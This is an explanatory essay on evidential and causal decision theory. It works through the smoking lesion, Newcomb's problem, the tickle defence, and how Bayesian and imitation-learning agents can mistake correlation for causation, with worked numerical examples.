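# Do learning agents with rich world models avoid confusing correlation with causation?

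## How a correlation can mislead a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that chooses, whether a person or a computer program) should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

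Nearly everyone in the field accepts some form of that rule, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. An outcome can be likely given an action because the action causes it, or because something else tends to cause both. An agent that knows only how often one thing follows another may treat these two cases alike, and so give up something it wants in order to avoid a harm that its action would never have caused. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a well-informed agent would make this mistake, and the same question arises for any system that learns what to do from data.

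### Seeing and doing

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of cases where A holds in which B also holds. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A).

Decisions need to take into account how likely each outcome is given each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not he studies. Once he uses the probability of passing given each choice, he correctly concludes that he should study.

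Choosing by conditional probability works in the studying example because studying helps people pass. But one event can make another more likely without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) lists what would happen if people chose by conditional probability regardless of causation. Patients would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms.

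The two absurdities have slightly different sources. People go to the doctor because they are ill, so the bad outcome causes the action. Low air pressure both moves the barometer's needle and brings the storm. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other.

A causal diagram makes this visible. Draw a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no arrows leading round in a circle. For a bodily lesion that inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, where smoking itself is harmless, the diagram is:

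smoking ← lesion → cancer

The diagram doubles as a recipe for probabilities. Take the probability of each variable given its direct causes, and multiply:

P(lesion, smoking, cancer) = P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

To intervene on smoking is to set it from outside, by law or by an experimenter's coin toss, so that the lesion no longer has any say in who smokes. Pearl's notation for this is do(smoking). On the diagram, one erases the arrow from lesion to smoking and leaves everything else alone, an operation for which *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's word "surgery". In the formula, one strikes out the matching factor:

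P(lesion, cancer | do(smoking)) = P(lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

The two kinds of probability differ because of the struck-out factor. Someone who sees a person smoking can reason backwards along the arrow and conclude that the person probably has the lesion, but someone who made the person smoke cannot draw that conclusion.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter define the operator by this same deletion for cases where a hidden state may influence both an agent's action and its next observation. They note that the operator has meaning only once someone specifies a causal graph. A table of how often smoking and cancer occur together does not provide that graph, however large the table is.

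*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) puts the same idea in equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term representing everything else that affects it. Intervening on smoking means deleting the smoking equation and substituting the chosen value wherever smoking appears in the other equations. The lesion equation doesn't change, because smoking doesn't appear in it.

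### Two rules for choosing

The two leading decision theories differ in which of these probabilities they put into the expected utility. Write a for an action, o for an outcome and U for utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(a, o)

with the sum running over all the outcomes. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest

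E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(a, o).

An EDT agent judges an action a by how good the news would be if it learned that it was going to do a, while a CDT agent judges it by how good things would be if it did a. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories agree in simple settings, where the action causes whatever correlates with it. The exam is such a case, as long as nothing else links studying to passing.

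CDT predates do-notation, and two of its founders, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, formulated it without special causal probabilities. In their versions, the agent lists the possible states of the things it cannot influence and works out how good each action would be in each state. It then averages those values for each action, weighting each state by its probability without conditioning on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the formulations of CDT recommend the same acts when their background assumptions hold. Those assumptions hold in the case that follows.

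### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, when people learned that smokers get cancer far more often than others, tobacco companies promoted the rival explanation that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, as Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The explanation was false. The smoking lesion is a thought experiment about what someone should do if she knew it was true.

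Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 90% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it get cancer. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows:

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion (200 people) | 160 | 144 | 40 | 36 |
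| Without the lesion (800 people) | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Everyone | 320 | 152 | 680 | 68 |

Among smokers, 152 out of 320 get cancer, so P(cancer | smoke) = 47.5%. Among abstainers, 68 out of 680 do, so P(cancer | abstain) = 10%. The whole gap, which makes smoking look very harmful, arises because half the smokers have the lesion, compared with about 6% of the abstainers.

If all 1,000 people were forced to smoke, 200 would still have the lesion. Of those, 180 would get cancer, as would 40 of the other 800, for a total of 220. The total would also be 220 if nobody could smoke, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 22%.

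Let smoking be worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100, and let her be unable to tell whether she has the lesion. An EDT agent who takes the population's frequencies as her own probabilities computes

smoke: 10 − 0.475 × 100 = −37.5
abstain: −0.10 × 100 = −10

and abstains. A CDT agent computes

smoke: 10 − 0.22 × 100 = −12
abstain: −0.22 × 100 = −22

and smokes. For this EDT agent the pleasure of smoking would have to be worth more than 37.5 before she lit a cigarette. For the CDT agent any pleasure at all is enough.

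We can also reach the CDT answer without averaging over whether the agent has the lesion. If she has it, smoking gives her −80 and abstaining −90. If she lacks it, smoking gives her 5 and abstaining −5. Smoking is better by 10 in either case, and her choice doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disputes that someone in this position should smoke. This agreement makes the case a good test, because a rule that has her abstain needs either repair or an argument that she would never be in the position described.

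Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can get everybody to adopt one decision theory, and compares the average utility under each theory. With the numbers above, CDT agents all smoke and average −12, while EDT agents all abstain and average −22, even though the cancer rate is the same in both populations. Sjölander proves that CDT never does worse than EDT on this measure if agents have correct models of the probabilities their theory uses and if holding a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to.

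Sjölander points out that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion would have no effect on smoking, because each person's rule and model would determine what they did (assuming the lesion affects neither). The 47.5% therefore depends on some people choosing in another way, such as by craving. A learning agent who applies the figure to herself assumes that her choice is as strong evidence of whether she has the lesion as those people's choices were of whether they had it.

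### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, is the standard reason for hesitating to conclude from the smoking lesion that an agent should ignore any correlation its action does not cause. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Her past predictions have been right 99% of the time. An EDT agent takes one box, because it values that choice at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A CDT agent takes both, because the money is already there or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. CDT agents then mostly leave with $1,000 and EDT agents with a million. Defenders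 of CDT reply that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice, and after more than fifty years the two camps still disagree. Neal calculates that the theories recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. According to Sjölander, which theory pays better depends on whether a person who switched from EDT to CDT would thereby change the prediction. With these sums, CDT pays better only if the switch would raise the chance of a "both boxes" prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Decision problems like this one and the smoking lesion are called Newcomblike because the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or a correlation with it, and not only on the choice's effects.

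### An agent that learns

So far the agent has known the percentages, but a real agent has to learn them. The cleanest model of a learner is the Bayesian one. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, called its hypothesis class, and gives each a starting probability, called its prior. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it gives to the data the agent sees. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. To predict something, it averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior.

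Suppose the agent gives two hypotheses a probability of one half each. Under the lesion hypothesis, the world is as in the table above. Under the direct hypothesis, there is no lesion, 32% of people smoke for reasons unrelated to their health, and smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 10% to 47.5%. The agent then reads a million medical records that list only smoking and cancer. Each possible record has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the agent still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half.

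Then the agent reads about ten people whom an experimenter assigned to smoke by coin toss. Two of them got cancer. The lesion hypothesis implies a 22% risk for such people, and the direct hypothesis implies 47.5%. The result is about five times as probable under the lesion hypothesis. The agent's confidence in that hypothesis, which a million records without random assignment could not change, rises from 50% to about 84%.

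Bayesian updating multiplies a hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. This is why the choice of hypothesis class matters so much, and why many results about Bayesian learners assume a "grain of truth", meaning that the class includes the process that generates the data and gives it a prior above zero.

Calling a learner's world model "rich" means at least that its hypothesis class is broad enough to make that assumption believable. At the theoretical extreme, the class contains every world that a computer program could simulate. People also use "rich" to mean that each hypothesis describes a lot, such as hidden states like the lesion, the mechanisms that connect them, and perhaps the agent's own body and reasoning. A class can be enormous without being rich in this second sense. For example, a learner could consider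 millions of different curves relating cigarettes per day to cancer risk, none of which includes a lesion.

### Belief, rule and data

An agent that wrongly abstains from smoking in the smoking lesion problem may have made an error in its beliefs, in its rule for turning beliefs into choices, or in its interpretation of what its data describe. Arguments on this topic often conflate these errors.

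Sjölander gives each agent one variable for its decision theory and another for its model of the population, since the model may be mistaken whatever the theory. An agent's choice can therefore change with its beliefs even if its decision theory stays the same. For example, an EDT agent who learns whether she has the lesion will smoke, because she expects −80 from smoking and −90 from abstaining if she has it, or 5 and −5 if she doesn't. Her conditional probabilities now account for the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence about it.

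Two agents can agree on every belief and still act differently if they use different probabilities to choose. As Neal remarks, an outside observer who sees that someone in this situation has decided to smoke will rationally conclude that she is likely to get cancer. A CDT agent can accept the observer's inference, put the probability of cancer given that she smokes at 47.5%, and smoke anyway, because her decision rule doesn't use that probability. An agent with excellent causal knowledge can therefore still choose badly if its decision rule doesn't use that knowledge.

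An EDT agent's choice depends on where her data came from. If her records came from an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, the cancer rate would be about 22% among both smokers and abstainers. Going by those rates, she would smoke, and she could decide this without a causal diagram. If the records were of people who smoked because they wanted to, she would abstain. An agent's own past actions are also data, and whether they resemble the experimental records or the ordinary ones depends on what led the agent to act.

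The main views differ on which of these to fix. Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT, held that an agent who uses all her evidence needs no causal rule, because once she notices her urge to smoke, smoking can bring her no further bad news (the tickle defence). Others hold that an agent must treat its own actions as interventions to avoid self-delusion, the error of taking an action it generated itself as evidence about hidden facts. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour gave philosophers an early version of that approach in 1994 by proposing to formulate CDT with causal models, as Schwarz recounts in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. A third view is that learning from one's own trials is enough, since an agent that has tried both options has seen what its actions lead to.

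Some writers would replace the rule instead. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which the agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure. Newcomb's predictor has modelled that procedure, but the lesion does not depend on it, so the agent takes one box and also smokes. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski finds it plausible that an agent could do without causal reasoning if it judged its options from the right "updateless" standpoint, roughly that of an agent choosing a policy before its evidence comes in. Demski then constructs a variant of the smoking lesion that CDT gets right and updateless EDT gets wrong.

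## The view that using all the evidence is enough

The EDT agent who gave up smoking relied on a 47.5% probability of cancer. That probability is right for someone about whom we know only that she smokes, but the agent knows much more about herself, and a Bayesian agent should condition on everything it knows. Defenders of EDT therefore argue that her mistake was leaving out evidence when she updated. If she included it, they say, she would smoke without needing a causal rule.

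### The urge as evidence

If a lesion leads people to smoke, it does so indirectly, most plausibly by causing a craving, and people usually notice their cravings. The tickle defence is named after this felt sign of the hidden cause.

Suppose that the lesion influences smoking only by producing an urge to smoke. Of the people with the lesion, 7/8 feel the urge, and of the people without it, 1/8 do. Among those who feel the urge 90% smoke, and among the rest 10% smoke, for reasons unconnected with the lesion. These numbers fit the earlier example, since they imply that 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 20% of people without it. In a population of 20,000 (large enough to avoid fractions of a person) they give:

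| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge (5,500 people) | 4,950 | 2,925 (59.1%) | 550 | 325 (59.1%) |
| No urge (14,500 people) | 1,450 | 115 (7.9%) | 13,050 | 1,035 (7.9%) |
| Everyone | 6,400 | 3,040 (47.5%) | 13,600 | 1,360 (10%) |

The bottom row repeats the old gap between smokers and abstainers, which arises because 77% of smokers feel the urge and only 4% of abstainers do. Among people who feel the urge there is no gap at all, and there is none among people who don't. An EDT agent who notices the urge computes

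smoke: 10 − 0.591 × 100 = −49.1
abstain: −0.591 × 100 = −59.1

and smokes. If she notices that she has no urge, she computes 2.1 for smoking and −7.9 for abstaining, and smokes as well. In both cases smoking wins by 10, the same margin that CDT gives it.

The urge screens off smoking from cancer: once she knows whether she has the urge, smoking carries no further information about cancer. If she notices the urge, she has to raise her estimate of her risk from 22% to 59.1%. But she does so before she chooses, and abstaining won't lower it.

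To get this far, she needs a record of people's urges as well as their smoking, and some reason to think that her urge indicates the same thing theirs did. She doesn't need a causal diagram or to find out whether she has the lesion.

### When conditioning equals intervening

The calculation is an instance of a general result, which Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, state as their first lemma. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what its actions achieve.) Let A be an action and Y an outcome, and let X be a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of A. Then

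P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

The reason lies in the factor that an intervention strikes out of the product formula, the action's probability given its direct causes. Once X fixes those causes, the factor is the same number in every term of the sum. It turns up in both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional probability and cancels, which leaves the formula for the intervention. In the example, 27.5% of people feel the urge, 16.25% feel it and get cancer, and the factor for smoking is 0.9:

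P(cancer | urge, smoke) = (0.9 × 16.25%) / (0.9 × 27.5%) = 59.1%

For abstaining, 0.1 takes the place of 0.9 and cancels in the same way.

The lemma requires the agent to know only the causes of the action. The agent does not need to know about the lesion, how it produces tumours, or anything else that affects the outcome.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the condition with a player in a sport like hockey. The player is healthy with probability 1/2, close to the goal with probability 1/2, and faces a healthy goalkeeper with probability 1/2. She shoots only when she is healthy and close, and a shot scores only if she is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. When she knows that she is healthy and close, she puts her chance of scoring at 1/2, whether she shoots on her own or someone makes her shoot. Her coach can see that she is close but not whether she is healthy. If he sees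 her shoot, he can infer that she is healthy, so he also puts the chance at 1/2. If he orders her to shoot, the shot tells him nothing about her health, and the chance is 1/4. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own actions is in the player's position, because it is aware of what causes them.

Conditioning can replace intervening only if the observed causes of an action leave each option some chance of happening. This condition can fail for an agent that knows a great deal about itself. For example, if a player always shoots when she is healthy and close to the goal, there are no cases in which she was healthy and close but passed. The probability of a goal given that she passes in that situation is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

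### Eells's argument from beliefs and desires

Cravings are easy to notice, but a hidden cause might act without producing any feeling. Eells argued that a rational agent still has the evidence she needs, because she knows her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a proposition about those beliefs and desires a metatickle.

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells holds that EDT gives the correct prescriptions in the smoking lesion and all cases like it, and that CDT gives the same ones. If he is right, calculating expected utility doesn't require causal notions. Unlike most defenders of EDT, he thinks the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, and that EDT, properly applied, recommends this.

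His argument turns on how a hidden cause could get a rational person to do anything. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the central assumption: the cause works "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that the act comes out best when he weighs his options. The agent believes this about the cause as well. Let R describe all her relevant beliefs and desires. Whatever the lesion has done to make her smoke, it has done by way of R, and she knows R. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, puts the conclusion in symbols. With C for the hidden cause and A for the act, it is

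P(C | A and R) = P(C | not-A and R).

The act then provides no evidence about the cause, and EDT and CDT rank the options the same way. In effect, Eells argues that a rational agent always meets the condition of Schulte and Poupart's lemma.

Eells's 1982 defence also assumed that smoking and cancer are independent once we know whether the lesion is present. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober dropped that assumption and based the defence only on claims about rational deliberation.

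That relies heavily on deliberation, and Huttegger objects that Eells's basic argument doesn't explain where the beliefs and desires in R come from, or whether they are the ones the agent starts with or ends up with. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a version in which the agent learns her beliefs and desires by watching herself deliberate. She works out the value of each act, notices that she is leaning towards one, treats the leaning as new evidence, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Huttegger reports that Brian Skyrms found no robust agreement between EDT and CDT at the end of such a process. Huttegger then changes one of its assumptions and builds models in which the two theories do agree, except when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

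Armendt bases an objection on that exception. Self-knowledge covers what leads up to a choice, but a slip happens afterwards. His example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Each also believes that the other will probably choose as she does, although neither influences the other. If a prisoner knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice may no longer give her evidence about the other's, and EDT then joins CDT in recommending that she confess. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen added that each might choose one thing and do the other, and that the prisoners' slips tend to coincide. Her beliefs and desires don't predict a slip, so her act is again evidence about the other prisoner's act, and EDT goes back to recommending silence.

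Eells and Sober answered that an agent who expects her act to follow the correlation however she deliberates should not see herself as facing a problem of rational choice. Armendt accepts this for that extreme case but seems right to deny that it covers the others, since slips, where an agent does something other than what she decided, can be correlated without making any act inevitable. EDT still has a problem when slips are rare. A prisoner who has almost settled on confessing can end up silent only by slipping, so her probabilities given silence describe the world in which she slips. The corresponding worry about smoking is a lesion that causes the urge to smoke and also occasionally makes people smoke after they have decided not to.

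In his own objection, Sobel grants Eells that deliberation ends with the act screened off from the hidden state. In his Popcorn Problem, a moviegoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that she will go to buy some only if the message influences her. Given that she goes, there is almost certainly popcorn, so EDT recommends going. She notices that she is now inclined to go, takes this as a sign of popcorn, and grows more confident that there is some. By the end she is convinced that there is popcorn whether or not she goes. Her act has become irrelevant to her belief, but she goes to the counter despite having had strong reason at the start to think the popcorn had sold out.

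CDT would also send her to the counter if it were applied to her final beliefs, so she made the mistake earlier, when she updated them. Her own calculation produced the inclination, but she believed the message had caused it, which is self-delusion in the sense defined earlier. A defender of EDT can reply that a competent Bayesian would keep track of where her inclinations came from. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that she can identify their sources, which is doubtful for influences she is unaware of.

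### Which smokers to compare oneself with

The idea that an agent should ask what causes her act leads to a more general defence that doesn't require a tickle. Someone who asks "what if I smoked?" and looks up the cancer rate among smokers is treating herself as a random draw from the people who smoke. Statisticians call this mistake selection bias. Similarly, people who leave good furniture out on the kerb are probably richer than average, but someone who puts her sofa out because of that correlation gains no evidence that she is rich, since she knows why the sofa is there.

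On this account, the smoker applies the frequencies of the wrong group, or reference class, to herself. Most smokers in the table followed a craving, whereas she would be choosing by working out expected utilities. So her reference class should be people who resemble her in the relevant ways and who also chose that way.

Sjölander's imagined population supports the point. If everyone is an EDT agent who applies the 47.5% figure to herself, nobody smokes, and the correlation that persuaded them to abstain disappears. If one in a hundred then smokes by accident, for reasons unrelated to the lesion, about 22% of both the accidental smokers and the abstainers get cancer. EDT agents who use those figures calculate an expected utility of −12 for smoking and −22 for abstaining, so they all smoke. The advice to abstain is therefore sound for an agent only if the people around her don't follow it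 for the same reasons she does.

The weak part of this argument is the phrase "in the relevant ways". Nobody has given a general rule for finding the right reference class, and one writer who put the argument in these terms later retracted it. To decide that the smokers in the table are unlike her, the agent must already have a view about what made them smoke and whether the same cause is affecting her. That view is causal information, even if she holds it as a belief about which people are similar. The argument shows that an EDT agent who has such beliefs will use them, but it doesn't explain how she would get them.

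A forum essay, *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, illustrates this view with a farmer who wants rain for his crops. Rain is more likely given that his lawn is wet, and his lawn will be wet if he runs the sprinklers. Critics say that evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends running them. But the farmer needs the probability of rain given that he runs the sprinklers, which can differ from the probability of rain given a wet lawn. Similarly, a die roll is more likely to be a four if it is even (1/3) than if it is odd, and a two is always even, but a roll of two can't be a four. If the farmer has run his sprinklers before, he knows that rain didn't follow, so EDT recommends leaving them off. The essay accepts the awkward consequence that a farmer who knew only that rain is more likely given a wet lawn, and that sprinklers wet the lawn, should turn them on.

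The essay treats smoking the same way. Abstaining because one can't stand tobacco is evidence of good health, but abstaining to avoid cancer is no evidence either way. This argument resembles the tickle defence, but the essay reaches a different conclusion from Eells on Newcomb's problem. The predictor foresees the choice whatever the agent's reasons for it, so no choice of reference class weakens the link between taking one box and finding the million. The essay therefore concludes that an EDT agent would smoke and take one box, whereas Eells concludes that she would smoke and take both.

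### When the records leave out the cause

Doctors tend to give HIV drugs to patients who are already very sick. Patients who take them may then die more often than patients who don't, even if the drugs save lives. Critics of EDT cite HAART, a combination of HIV drugs, as a case in which EDT would withhold a treatment that works.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients are gravely ill and half are mildly ill. The drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 30% in grave cases and from 10% to 6% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the grave cases and 10% of the mild ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 138 die, and of the 500 untreated patients, 70 die. A doctor who looks only at these totals sees a death rate of 27.6% with the drug and 14% without it.

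One reply, in the discussion under the forum essay, is that an EDT doctor would never rely on the totals, because she has taken the patient's vital signs and conditions on them as well as on the treatment. This reply works if doctors prescribed on the basis of severity alone. Conditioning on severity then meets the lemma's requirement, and the doctor finds 30% against 50% for a grave case and prescribes the drug.

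Critics then suppose that the records don't mention severity. Even if the doctor examines her own patient thoroughly, she can't look up how similarly ill patients fared. Defenders reply that nobody can find the right answer without the information it depends on. Critics respond that statisticians can find it without observing the confounder, and that the best-known way is random assignment.

A CDT doctor with the same records is no better off, because the records don't determine the probability of death given do(drug) either. The EDT doctor need not believe that the drug kills. If she knows that doctors tend to give it to sicker patients, she should take seriously the hypothesis that this explains the deaths. But the totals fit a harmful drug equally well. As with the million records of smoking and cancer, she is left with her prior, and the advice to use all the evidence doesn't help her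 until she has results from a trial.

Fast sprinters are likely to own gold medals, but putting on a medal makes nobody faster. A critic in the same discussion argues that the underlying problem is one of language, because EDT cannot express the difference between seeing someone wear a medal and deciding to wear one. A defender replies that the decision is itself an event that one can condition on like any other, and that people who decide to put on a medal are no faster than average. The defender concedes that this won't distinguish every causal structure from every other, but thinks it is enough for the smoking lesion. The critic answers that anyone who writes down sensible rules for such "arbitrary decisions" will end up with the rules for do(a). If so, the sophisticated evidentialist has adopted the causal theory.

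### When the best act changes nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, tries to show that there is something in causal reasoning that EDT can't imitate even by conditioning on every confounder. Your computer works well apart from an occasional freeze, you know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, for two reasons:

1. Leaving it alone won't affect how likely it is to work.
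2. Tinkering with it will make it less likely to work.

In terms of conditional probability, the first is P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and the second is P(works | tinker) < P(works). The two conflict because P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each act is. Suppose the computer works 95% of the time if you leave it alone and 60% of the time if you tinker, and there is a 10% chance that you will tinker. Then P(works) is 91.5%, and leaving the computer alone raises the probability to 95%. Under EDT, going to the cinema therefore counts as a way to make the computer more likely to work.

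The argument applies even if the agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts. Vassend requires only that her beliefs be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to them. But the proof requires the probability of tinkering with the computer to be above zero. If it is zero, the average equals 95% and both statements hold.

Causal decision theory can handle the pair. Vassend models a mechanism that works when one of its parts matches a varying state, which the part normally tracks. Forcing the part into a fixed position breaks the tracking, so the chance of a match falls to the probability that the state happens to suit that position. Not intervening leaves the causal diagram and its probabilities unchanged.

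An evidentialist can give up the first statement and say that leaving the computer alone does raise the probability that it works, compared with an average that includes the chance of tinkering. EDT then still recommends leaving it alone, by 95% to 60%. Vassend considers this reply but sees a drawback, because an agent often lacks exact figures and has to reason her way to the choice through the two statements. But the evidentialist can also reach the choice from the computer's good record, which dates from a time when nobody was tinkering with it and so is already evidence for P(works | leave alone). Nobody in the example mistakes a correlation for a cause, and the objection is stronger against EDT as an account of why the choice is right than against EDT as a guide to making it.

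Vassend's answer to a different reply bears more directly on the whole view. An evidentialist might say that EDT only tells an agent how to use her conditional probabilities and puts no limits on how she arrives at them. Vassend points out that she could then simply set her probability of cancer given smoking equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)). She would smoke, without any appeal to urges or metatickles, and the difference between EDT and CDT would all but disappear. For the debate to have any substance, there must be limits on how an evidentialist may justify her probabilities.

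Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, welcomes the convergence that Vassend treats as a threat. He proposes that, as part of the meaning of "causation", beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deciding. EDT and CDT then become the subjective and objective sides of a single rule. In realistic cases Price sides with the causalists and holds that evidentialists should agree with them. In the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem he recommends taking one box, and says that causation is strange there. His proposal reconciles the two theories, but it presupposes an agent whose conditional probabilities already respect causal structure, and a learner's may not yet do so.

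### Population averages and the agent's own case

Evidentialists can still defend EDT despite Sjölander's proof that CDT does at least as well on average, because that result depends on what his agents take into account.

He first shows that if all the agents have correct models of the same population, everyone who follows EDT performs the same act, and so does everyone who follows CDT. When everybody performs the same act a, average utility is E[U | do(a)]. CDT picks the act that maximizes this average, and EDT may pick another.

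Sjölander defines an EDT agent as one who maximises E[U | a] over the whole population, without conditioning on any facts about herself. Such an agent ignores her urge to smoke even if she feels it. The theorem therefore applies to the agent who abstains because of the 47.5%, but not to the agent who conditions on her urge and smokes.

Population averages can mislead a CDT agent too. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off abstaining, and each person scores 1 for the act that suits her and 0 for the other. CDT agents who rely on correct averages all smoke, and their mean score is 0.6. If each chose the act that suited her, the mean would be 1. Sjölander calls the rule of maximising one's own expected utility under intervention "personal decision theory". Sjölander proves that no theory does better if each agent's model of her own case is correct and, as before,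 a theory affects utility only through the act.

He remarks that at this level it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility. What happens to a particular person if she smokes is the same whether she chose to smoke or somebody made her. This helps the evidentialist only under a very demanding assumption, because a correct model of one's own case, in Sjölander's sense, gives the exact utility of each act, with no uncertainty left. The agent already knows whether she will get cancer if she smokes and whether she will if she doesn't, so her choice tells her nothing new.

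Real agents know more about themselves than the population average tells them, but they lack that complete self-knowledge. Schulte and Poupart's lemma is more useful to them because it shows how much self-knowledge is enough. If an agent observes every direct cause of her action, conditioning gives her the same answer as intervening for any option those causes leave open, even if she is wholly uncertain about her lesion and her prospects.

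## The view that an agent's own actions must be treated as interventions

Some agents cannot observe the causes of their actions because they learned to act by copying someone else. A program that learns to drive from recordings has the drivers' steering and braking, but not everything the drivers saw. When it takes over the car, the program will sometimes brake only because drivers sometimes brake on such roads. If it then interprets its own braking as it would a driver's, it will conclude that something is probably in the way.

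Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, proposed a general rule for avoiding this kind of self-delusion. An agent should condition on its observations and treat its own actions as interventions. It then learns from the consequences of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

They explain the idea with a statistician who fits a model to some data D and then uses the model to generate a simulated sample S. She would not feed S back into the model as if it were new data, because S only reflects what she already believes. Now suppose that the source of the data reads her simulated sample and replies with new data D′, which depend on it. She has to take S into account to make sense of the reply. So she uses S when she works out how probable each hypothesis makes D′, but she ignores how probable each hypothesis made S. With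 θ for the hypothesis and ∝ for "proportional to", her posterior is

P(θ | D, do(S), D′) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ) × P(D′ | D, S, θ)

Ordinary conditioning would multiply by one more factor, P(S | D, θ). An agent that acts on its own predictions is in the statistician's position at every step, and its actions correspond to the simulated data.

### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A learner builds a model from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

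Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. For the expert, P(a | θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise. While the learner only watches, it should condition on the expert's actions. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1, so the learner correctly predicts a prize.

Then the learner has to choose a box itself, by imitating the expert. It doesn't know θ, so its model gives each box a probability of 1/2, and it picks one at random. Say it picks box 1. If it conditions on that choice, it computes

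P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

and expects a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Its true chance of a prize is 1/2.

To treat the choice as an intervention, the learner replaces the expert's P(a | θ) with the probability that its own procedure gave to box 1. Call this q. Since the learner chose without knowing θ, q is the same wherever the prize is, and it cancels:

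P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × q) / (1/2 × q + 1/2 × q) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Once the learner has seen what is in the box, which we can call o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening drops the factor P(a | θ) and changes nothing else. The action still appears in the last factor, because the learner needs to know which box it opened to learn anything from finding a frog. If there is a frog in box 1, the intervening learner concludes that the prize is in box 2. The conditioning learner had already ruled out box 2, so both of its hypotheses now have probability zero and it can't update. With a less reliable expert, it could still update, but it would be too confident of finding a prize.

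Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction if the learner can see θ before it chooses. The self-deluded learner is like the coach in their hockey example, if he ordered a player to shoot and then took the shot as a sign that she is healthy.

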